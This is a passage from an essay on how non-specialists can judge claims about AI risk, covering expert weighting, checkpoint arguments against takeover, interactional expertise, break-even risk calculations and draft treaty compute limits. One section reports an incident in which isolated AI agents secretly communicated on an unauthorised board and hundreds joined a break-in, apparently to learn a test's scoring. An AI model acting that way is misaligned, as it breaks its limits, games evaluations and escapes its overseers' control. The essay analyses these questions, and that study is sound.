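Some invented numbers give an idea of how far a lay reader falls short of Yudkowsky's ideal. Suppose that only 10% of the arguments on some technical question are sound. A lay reader approves 70% of the sound ones but also 40% of the unsound ones. An expert approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently. Of 1,000 arguments, 100 are then sound, and the approvals work out like this:

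| Who approves | Sound arguments | Unsound arguments | Chance that an approved argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader | 70 | 360 | 16% |
| The expert | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both | 56 | 72 | 44% |

Multiplying odds gives the same results. The odds that an argument is sound start at 1 to 9. The reader's approval multiplies those odds by 70/40, or 1.75, and the expert's approval multiplies them by 80/20, or 4. With both approvals, the odds are 7 to 9, a probability of about 44%.

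On these numbers, a reader who finds an argument convincing should still think it is probably wrong, and should give the expert's opinion more weight than their own. But when experts disagree, the reader may have only their own opinion to go on. If a second expert, as reliable as the first, calls the argument unsound, that divides the odds by 4 and the two experts' opinions cancel out. The reader is then back at 16%, while a reader who had found the same argument unconvincing would be at about 5%. Neither has reason to be confident that the argument is sound, but the first should think it about three times as likely.

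The better readers are at judging arguments, the less an expert's approval adds. Someone who approved 95% of sound arguments and only 5% of unsound ones could reach 68% confidence alone that an argument they approved was sound, and the expert's approval would raise that to 89%. Someone who approved 99% of sound arguments and 0.1% of unsound ones would reach 99.1% alone, and the expert would add less than one percentage point. How far a reader's own judgment screens off the expert's is therefore a matter of degree, and people who have just read an easy popular account tend to overestimate how well they can judge the argument.

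Agreement between a reader and an expert, like agreement between experts, is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose that every unsound argument that fools the expert also fools the reader, and that the expert approves every sound argument the reader does. They then both approve 70 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones, so 28% of the arguments they both approve are sound, slightly less than the share among all the arguments the expert approves. A vivid argument about AI could easily fool both of them.

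Few people are equally good at judging every step of an argument. A reader who judges a whole argument poorly may still be as good as anyone at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. The marketing professionals who judged an AI's pricing analysis caught its flaw more often when they saw the steps separately, so it makes sense to break an argument into steps before judging it.

### One sceptical argument, premise by premise

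Swoboda and colleagues turn three popular arguments against worrying about human extinction from AI into numbered premises. The one closest to the control claim is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, creating a fully automated economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
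3. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions along the way.

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI driving them to extinction and turn the computers off. According to ZDNET's headline, he told people to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk is "no computer scientist". But Schmidt's argument uses no computer science, so Musk was as entitled to assess it as anyone.

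The argument is stronger than it first looks, because if an AI must pass every checkpoint, people need to stop it at only one. That holds only if the AI can't bypass the checkpoints, and an outsider can ask whether it could bypass each one. For example, refusing to give a system access to weapons offers little protection if it can take that access itself.

The list shouldn't include being able to shut the system down. People who think AI will be hard to control deny that this will be possible, so including it assumes what the argument needs to prove. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because people may fail to prevent a disaster even when they are able to, as governments have with most wars.

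Outsiders can also judge whether some premises are plausible. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. But people still clear forests and decide which plants to keep based on what they find useful. Dependence might give an AI a reason to keep some people working, but not to leave them in charge, and that reason would last only until machines could do the work.

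| Premise | What an outsider can test | What needs technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There are several distinct checkpoints | Whether an AI could avoid any of them | Whether capabilities could jump past one without warning |
| People choose whether to build it | Whether rival companies have ever agreed to stop | Whether developers would recognise a dangerous system before finishing it |
| It depends on people until the economy is automated | Whether dependence would keep people in charge | How soon machines could run power stations and chip factories |
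| It needs people to grant it access to weapons | Whether "grant" leaves out theft | Whether it could break into well-defended networks |
| People can shut it down | Whether this assumes the conclusion | Whether it could copy itself or hide what it was doing |
| People can intervene at any checkpoint | Whether people take such opportunities | Whether monitoring would alert them in time |

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and keep backup copies of itself. Most of this follows from their definition of superintelligence, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. An outsider should be as suspicious of this reply as of the argument it answers. The definition doesn't establish that anyone will build such a system,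 or that exceeding people is enough to beat them from any starting position. For example, a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent club player.

They think the first checkpoint, before anyone has built a superintelligence, is more promising. But it requires developers to recognise the danger and rivals to cooperate, and they doubt either will happen. Their evidence about cooperation is that no leading company joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, where one of them works. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so that evidence is a little dated. But a reader can see without knowing how training works that one company's pause after an embarrassing accident isn't an agreement between rivals.

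Readers need to know even less about computing to judge the other two arguments. The Argument from Human Frailty claims that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, and concludes that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. The claim is true but useless if every bad outcome counts as somebody's failing. Otherwise, there may be exceptions, such as researchers who each act sensibly but whose results are dangerous in combination. Even if reducing recklessness helps, it doesn't follow that studying takeovers is a waste.

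According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation and biased systems. Whether it does is a question about money, laws and news coverage, which Swoboda and colleagues answer from public sources. In 2024, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. An outsider can also see that the argument has no bearing on whether AI will be hard to control, because a warning can distract people and still be true.

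The case for worry deserves the same treatment. In the paper's summary, an AI that can improve itself might become superintelligent quickly. The last step assumes that this has happened and concludes that people could hardly regain control. That is a legitimate way to describe a possibility, but logic can't show how likely the AI is to become superintelligent quickly.

A reader who has found all these flaws should not make too much of that, because the paper pieced the three sceptical arguments together from interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. Such arguments are usually easier to fault than the ones people make at length. Narayanan and Kapoor's case about how slowly organisations adopt new technology, for instance, doesn't depend on any of the three.

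### Learning a field's language without doing its work

Some outsiders learn much more than they need to check an argument's logic. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes interactional expertise, a level of knowledge between having no expertise in a science and being able to contribute to it. That paper defined it as enough to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". Collins and Evans's *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) defines it more strictly, as fluency in the language that specialists use with one another, including much that they never write down. People acquire it by spending a long time with specialists, and they can do so without learning to do the work.

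The main example is Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972. He attended nearly every conference and workshop in the field for about ten years from the mid-1990s. He could discuss physics over lunch, even though he couldn't do the calculations or help build the detectors.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of whether Collins, a sociologist, could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in that field sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine more then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins, and tried to say which. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* ran the story in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins insists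 that he wasn't fooling anyone and that his answers showed real understanding.

They probably did, within limits. The two judges who made a choice had a one in four chance of both picking Collins by guessing, so the result doesn't show that he sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did. The test also excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

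Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects to the test's ban on mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also argues that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who had passed the test.

A second test, in 2015, is relevant to that disagreement. Collins answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer gave it between 1 and 4 points, so each person could score at most 32.

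| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists familiar with the subject | Marks from two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists scored well below Collins, although they had far more training in physics. This is evidence against the idea that a general scientific background prepares someone for a specialised question, though the test consisted of eight questions in words and doesn't show who would better referee a paper full of equations. It also suggests that a programmer who has never worked on controlling AI may not judge claims about AI much better than a journalist who has covered the subject for years.

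The marking matters even more here, because most outsiders have to judge other people's answers. The two social scientists who knew nothing about the field gave everyone about the same marks. The two who knew something about it ranked the groups much as the specialists did, so moderate knowledge may be enough to recognise a good answer, even if it isn't enough to give one. Training in another kind of physics was a less reliable help. When Collins later asked an optical physicist and a particle physicist to mark the answers, one gave the gravitational-wave physicists clearly higher marks than everyone else, including Collins, and the other's marks were close to random. These groups are very small, and the markers who knew Collins's work may have recognised how he thinks.

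By 2015 Collins was also out of date. One question was about which problems engineers could reduce by building a detector underground. Collins thought his answer was right and the physicists' was wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but specialists had since changed their minds about which source of interference mattered most. AI changes much faster, so someone who learned the subject in 2023 and then stopped talking to researchers could be confidently wrong by now.

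Interactional expertise also includes knowing which publications specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed to detect gravitational waves decades before anyone else did, published a paper that would have been sensational if true. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had lost his credibility in the field, but an outsider reading the paper could not have known this.

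In AI, someone who spends five years among safety researchers will learn to ignore different people from someone who spends them among sceptical academics.

Collins and Evans worry that people will claim interactional expertise too easily. They ask how long a person has spent talking with specialists, and whether the person could answer a specialist's questions about the substance of the field. Parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism had a strong interest in the question and vivid experience of the symptoms, but they couldn't learn what causes autism from either. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot all day learns a lot about using chatbots, but doesn't necessarily learn whether a later system will resist being switched off.

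Most people will never spend ten years among AI researchers, but they can still do some useful checking. They can look at a speaker's interests and track record. Collins and Evans also suggest asking whether a claim contradicts itself or what the speaker has said before, which takes hardly any scientific knowledge.

Some outsiders also have knowledge that the recognised experts lack. After the Chernobyl disaster, government scientists advised sheep farmers in Cumbria on radioactive fallout. The farmers knew more than the scientists about how sheep behave and how rainwater moves on the hills, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. A hospital manager who has watched tired staff ignore alarms may likewise know something about how people supervise AI that its developers don't.

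Even real interactional expertise may be better for asking questions than for answering them. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same optical arrangement as the full-size detectors. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce new kinds of noise, but he thought dealing with them would take hard work and wasn't a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, though he was drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist. LIGO still detected gravitational waves in 2015, so the unknown noise evidently didn't prevent the project from succeeding.

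### What the public record can establish

People without technical training can often establish the facts of an incident even when they can't judge what it means for later systems. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the previous month's break-in. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

The dates alone are informative. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing delay.

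This partly answers Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. People noticed after the attack was over, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. Noticing that late is good enough for a break-in at a website, but not for the disasters Schmidt was asked about.

According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures deserve more trust than OpenAI's word alone, but they aren't fully independent of it, since the outside investigators presumably relied on OpenAI for many of the records.

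The 700 agents that joined the attack were in contact with one another, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions, and their number is weaker evidence of a general tendency than it sounds. About 500 others apparently didn't join, but nobody should count them as evidence of good behaviour without knowing whether they declined, were busy with something else or never had the chance.

The accounts differ most on what the agents wanted. According to The Straits Times, they were looking for secret information to use in the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Both descriptions could be true, because the details of the scoring are also secret. The difference could still matter, because stealing answers helps with one test, while a habit of finding out what earns points could affect almost any task that developers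 score. A lay reader can see why this distinction is important, but working out an agent's aims from its messages takes specialists, and METR's wording suggests that even they weren't certain.

The reports are least useful for settling the dispute between LeCun and Amodei about more capable systems. Collins and Evans mention people who saw a train crash into a nuclear fuel flask without damaging it and didn't know how to interpret what they had seen. The intact flask shows only what happened at that speed and angle. Likewise, the Hugging Face break-in shows only what one company's agents did in July 2026, in one test and behind one set of barriers.

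To go further, someone would have to find out whether other models behave the same way in other tests, whether better barriers stop them, and whether the training that makes agents more capable also makes them more likely to look for ways around the rules. A non-expert can ask how later systems will differ from those in the reports, much as Collins asked Barish about the prototype.

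## The case that "do not build it" is sound advice without technical knowledge

If nobody builds those later systems, it doesn't matter how they would differ from today's. A version of this advice came up in the 2014 comment thread under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. Two commenters were arguing about instrumental rationality, which is skill at finding effective ways to reach any goal. One worried that a very capable AI would use this skill against people. The other answered that if instrumental rationality is dangerous, "don't bulld [sic] it that way".

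The worried commenter asked how anyone could build an AI without that skill, or keep the skill from developing, and how anyone would persuade AI designers to do so. The other commenter suggested giving the AI accuracy as its goal. The worried commenter asked why accurate beliefs would make the AI nice, and neither of them returned to the question of how to persuade the designers.

"Don't build it" appeals to people who can't program because, unlike the technical advice "don't build it that way", it doesn't depend on somebody knowing another way to build it. But somebody still has to persuade the designers to follow the advice.

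### Not building, containing and switching off

Someone who digs up an old artillery shell can leave it alone without knowing anything about fuses, but they would need to know what sets it off to store it safely. Similarly, people can follow advice not to build superintelligence without the technical knowledge they would need to build it safely.

| Advice | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
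| Do not build it | Everyone who could build it refrains, and they can tell when they are getting close |
| Keep it contained | The barriers have no gap that the system can find, and nobody lets it out |
| Switch it off | People notice the danger in time, can reach every copy and are willing to do without it |

Whether containment works depends on the system's abilities and its barriers. In the 2014 thread, one commenter thought boxing an AI would be easy, since prisons hold most humans. Another agreed that a perfect box was possible if no information about the outside world ever leaked in, but said an AI inside it wouldn't be much use for anything besides Pac-Man. Companies want agents that can search the web and run other people's software, so they have to decide how much access is safe, and in July OpenAI got that wrong with agents far short of superintelligence.

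Whether a system can be switched off depends on technical facts too. Not building a superintelligence is safe regardless of how it would work, because it wouldn't exist. But the advice can still fail if somebody ignores it or builds one without realising, and its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits.

### When ignorance does not matter

Suppose that building a superintelligence brings a benefit *B* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. Not building it counts as zero. The average result of building is then

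(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). That value is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe above which building a system is worse than not building it.

| Size of the loss | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 99 times the benefit | 1% |
| 9,999 times the benefit | 0.01% |

Technical knowledge mostly helps with estimating *p*, while comparing *L* with *B* is largely a matter of ethics.

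A voter whose break-even risk is 0.01% doesn't need to know whether the actual risk is 1% or 30%, because both are far too high. Ten years of studying machine learning might change this voter's estimate but probably wouldn't change their vote. Technical knowledge matters much more to someone whose break-even risk is 1%, because a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk at 1% or less. The advice not to build therefore holds despite disagreement among experts only if the break-even risk is below every credible estimate.

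The break-even risk, above which building AI isn't worth it, can't be lower than LeCun's estimate, which is roughly zero. A voter who says "don't build it" therefore has to think his estimate isn't credible, which is a fairly modest judgement about an expert. The same reasoning can also support building it. Someone who considers the loss no greater than the benefit has a break-even risk of at least 50%, well above most researchers' estimates, and can say "build it" with just as little technical knowledge.

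People can also abuse the formula by making *L* enormous. If the loss includes every person who might ever live, almost any non-zero risk is too high. By the same calculation, particle accelerators should not be built either, because nobody can prove that they have no chance of destroying the Earth. The advice "do not build it" is much more persuasive when many informed people put the risk at several per cent.

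*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. It says that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and share the view of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers aren't on track to solve alignment in time, but they don't ask readers to accept that view.

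Yudkowsky and Soares's own case depends much more on knowledge of computing. They claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and a reader can hardly assess that claim without a view on how training works. But a reader who thinks they are probably wrong can still support the ban they want.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 requires even less of its signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among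 the signatories. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Prince Harry presumably can't judge whether a training method is safe, but the statement leaves that to scientists. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders, so the ban stays in place while the experts disagree. A non-expert can easily check that the field has not reached a consensus that the technology is safe, because its members give an average risk of 18%. The weak point is that the statement doesn't say who would decide whether a consensus is "broad". If 90% of specialists came to think superintelligence safe, the other 10% might still say there was no consensus.

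### Whether obstruction takes knowledge

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made the most thorough case for considering a slowdown before the idea was popular. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complains that people worried about AI spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then said it was unrealistic to get people not to build a bad one.

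She also answers the objection that regulators know too little about AI to regulate it well. She replies that "obstruction doesn't need discernment". Breaking a car takes much less understanding than making it run well, and badly designed rules slow things down unintentionally all the time. Opponents of genetic engineering held it back without knowing how it works.

Grace also argues that restraint is ordinary. Governments and scientists have held back human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering over safety or ethics, even though she thinks each has economic value. A scientist in China went to prison for editing babies' genes, without anything like a world government arranging it. Hardly anyone eats sand, because few people think it would do them good. Grace suggests that if people understood that a machine would probably kill them, most would choose not to build it, even without a treaty.

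The sand example has the same problem as the advice in the 2014 thread. Most people who build AI don't think it will probably kill them. A designer who thinks the risk is 0.1%, and that building AI is worthwhile if the risk is below 1%, has no reason to stop. Hearing that the public is frightened won't change the designer's estimate of the risk. Stopping the designer would take technical evidence or a law. Grace thinks convincing about ten leaders of AI companies might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

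In another of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years from the 1970s. She says the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. The ban shows that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but also how much harm it can do by blocking technology indiscriminately, assuming that a vaccine would have worked.

Deciding when to obstruct AI development probably does take judgment. Grace lists several reasons why fast progress now might be safer. Frequent small advances may give people a better idea of what systems can do than a sudden jump would. Safety research may also be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case pausing too early would waste a limited chance to pause. Grace thinks these arguments could go either way, and she is only tentatively in favour of slowing down. A non-expert can follow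 the arguments but would struggle to say which is right, so "slow down now" depends more on technical facts than "don't build it" does.

### Rivals

What is good advice for everyone may be bad advice for one company or country. Grace shows this with a game in which two sides choose whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a side with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth ten units. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both sides have. One player's average results are now:

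| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| This player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player should now copy the other, and both do best if both hold back. With her payoffs, this is true for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each player should build whatever the other does, and above 90%, neither should build.

Grace says her numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. The game also makes racing look better in a less obvious way, because a player who holds back loses ten units whether the rival conquers everything or destroys everything. Many people who talk about losing the race to China seem to make a similar assumption, though few would say that defeat, terrible as they may think it, is as bad as everyone dying.

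In a second invented example, the loss from catastrophe is 99 times the benefit, *B*, and everyone shares the benefit, whoever builds. A careful company could build with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The average result is 0.98*B* − 0.02 × 99*B*, or −1.0*B*, so the company shouldn't build if no one else could. But a careless rival might build with a 5% chance of catastrophe, for an average result of −4.0*B*. If the rival is more than 25% likely to build when the careful company abstains, abstaining is worse than building.

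This is roughly how a company can believe its product is too dangerous and still build it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The calculation assumes that building first stops the rival. If the rival builds anyway, the world faces both risks. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, and the result is about −5.9*B*, worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If the rival is otherwise certain to build, going first makes sense only if it has at least a 39% chance of stopping the rival. Companies that justify racing this way rarely explain how their lead would make anyone else stop.

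A ban that everyone keeps is worth zero, and every other option here is worth less. Inspectors would have to be good, but not perfect. If one careless builder might break the ban, it is still better than letting the careful company build as long as the chance of a breach is below 25%, which is about 1.4% a year over twenty years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that finds the world's AI chips, tracks new ones and monitors how people use them. This is more feasible because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Thousands of chips, and the electricity they use, are also much harder to hide than a computer program.

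Supporters of the proposal admit that it has drawbacks. It would give up some useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course helps those governments more. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports a more hopeful view. Ord, a philosopher, expects that if progress is gradual, the United States and China will eventually be able to see the danger in existing systems rather than having to extrapolate, and could then agree not to build superintelligence. That may well happen, but only if the systems become frightening before they become uncontrollable, and a non-expert can't tell which will come first.

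### The cost of waiting

The argument so far has assumed that waiting does no harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread worry about AI, now emphasises the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others use, and instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary human mortality, which a superintelligence might be able to treat.

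The break-even formula can produce a very high acceptable 
risk on paper. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would give them 1,400. The benefit is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives a similar figure, but he says it shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. His other models allow for progress in safety research and for people valuing distant years less, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

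Bostrom counts only people who already exist. If future generations count too, the loss from extinction is vastly greater than 40 years per living person, and the break-even risk drops, perhaps to a tiny fraction of 1%. Two people could agree on every technical fact about AI and still give opposite advice because only one of them counts people who haven't been born. In a forum post, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the paper leaves out other important factors that affect which timing is best overall.

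Few people are choosing between building superintelligence now and never building it. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes waiting, and the harm from waiting is easier to estimate than the harm from never building. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Whether a year of safety research could achieve that is a technical question, but a reduction of that size doesn't seem outlandish.

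A long delay is harder to justify on the same terms. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and cares only about people alive now, shouldn't wait more than about 14 years, because by then 10% of them would have died anyway. Scher and colleagues say their agreement might have to last for decades. Their argument that 10% is unacceptable therefore depends on giving weight to future people, on a higher estimate of the risk, or on doubting that superintelligence would end death. That doubt is reasonable. Medicine will also improve during the delay, and Grace thinks AI built for medical research could do much of what people hope for from superintelligence.

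For many of the settings he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AI is very capable, then pausing briefly before full deployment. His abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let researchers study the dangerous system itself. But the developers would have to recognise when to pause, keep the system contained while they studied it, and resist pressure to release it. The plan gives up the main attraction of "don't build it", which is that it works even if nobody understands the system.

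The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that the race towards superintelligence may stop him from reaching 65. He is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom wants to lengthen, but he would rather not take the risk of building superintelligence.

### What counts as "it"

A law against building superintelligence has to define what it bans, and lawmakers need computing specialists for that. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines artificial superintelligence in *Article II* as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition makes clear what its drafters fear, but an inspector couldn't use it, because no one could test conclusively for that ability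 without humanity being destroyed.

The draft therefore restricts things that an inspector can measure. One is the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ to report it first. The other is the number of chips in one place. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a high-end AI chip, has to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

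The chip limit supports the training limit, because a small secret cluster would have to run for a long time to break it. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and real training might use half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about two weeks to reach the reporting level and four years to reach the banned level. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and the chip limit is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

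Scher and colleagues use the same limits on training and explain why they are so low. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, while setting it too low would do less harm, though the harm could still be considerable. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it under these limits. People could keep using existing models, but a legislator who expected the ban to apply only to some future machine might be surprised that it covered new versions of ordinary products.

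A fixed limit also becomes weaker over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 3.2 × 10²⁵ at the start. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky wanted the limit to fall over the years for this reason. He also wrote that he might make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop it at once if it complicated matters. Dropping it would keep the advice simple but give up some of the medical progress that Bostrom worries about losing. The later draft treaty is less strict and lets its council permit safe work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote.

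Another way to keep up with better methods is to restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that controlling computation alone wouldn't stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. It discusses how inspectors could check for prohibited research, but takes no position on where the boundary should lie. Somebody would have to decide whether a paper on making training more efficient is a contribution to superintelligence or just a way to save electricity. A politician would need expert help to decide that, and many of the best-qualified experts would be people whose work the ban might end.

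Some critics think these difficulties are fatal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes one of them, Fearon, who asks how we can "constructively define" something that we can't currently conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an undefined danger must be imaginary, but it doesn't help much with writing a law.

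Quarantine is a better precedent. Ports held ships from infected places for weeks, centuries before anyone had seen a germ. Officials couldn't define the danger, so they went by something they could observe that tended to accompany it, where a ship had come from, and accepted that many healthy crews would be held unnecessarily. A limit on computation works the same way. It will stop some harmless projects and may miss a dangerous one that uses a method nobody has thought of.

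The lack of a definition can also stall negotiations. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on what they are. Russia and Türkiye insist on a definition before they will discuss any rules. A government that opposes a ban on superintelligence could use the same tactic. Non-experts can recognise this tactic without settling the definition, but they need specialists to propose a limit that is hard to dismiss.

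### Who sets the acceptable risk

In surgery, the patient decides what risk is worth taking. If Bostrom's comparison is right, everyone alive is a patient, and a few companies are now making that decision for them.

Those companies have reasons to accept more risk than other people would. A founder who succeeds gets wealth and a place in history on top of whatever everyone else gets, but loses one life, like anyone else, if it goes wrong. If the founder's personal loss would be nine times the gain, the founder's break-even risk is 10%, while someone with less to gain may have a break-even risk of 1%, without either having miscalculated. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity. But its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity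 as a whole.

The companies' pauses in 2026 haven't changed who decides. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That is a serious step for a company with impatient investors, but it is closer to "keep it contained" than to "don't build it", and OpenAI will judge for itself when the safeguards are good enough. Other powerful people have declined to slow down at all, including Trump, who said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

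Opinion polls give some idea of what the public would choose. According to a summary posted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents to an American poll issued with the statement said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The gap is too big to dismiss, but the wording helps to explain it. Few people will oppose proof of safety when the question doesn't mention what they would give up to get it, and many dislike the word "unregulated". A better poll would ask how many years people would wait for a possible cure for cancer to reduce the chance of extinction from, say, 5% to 1%.

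People could answer that question sensibly without knowing how to program, because it includes the probabilities and they only have to decide what they value. The poll would still cover only one country, though the risk is to every country. The answers might also be hasty, since few respondents would have spent more than a minute on the trade-off. Governments have occasionally asked ordinary people to spend much longer on such a question. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a dispute over genetic research to a board of residents.

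## How well non-specialists have judged when tested

The Cambridge dispute was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Harvard wanted a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-strictest of four federal safety levels. Some scientists, including the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald, feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause disease. Others, including eminent colleagues of his, thought this very unlikely.

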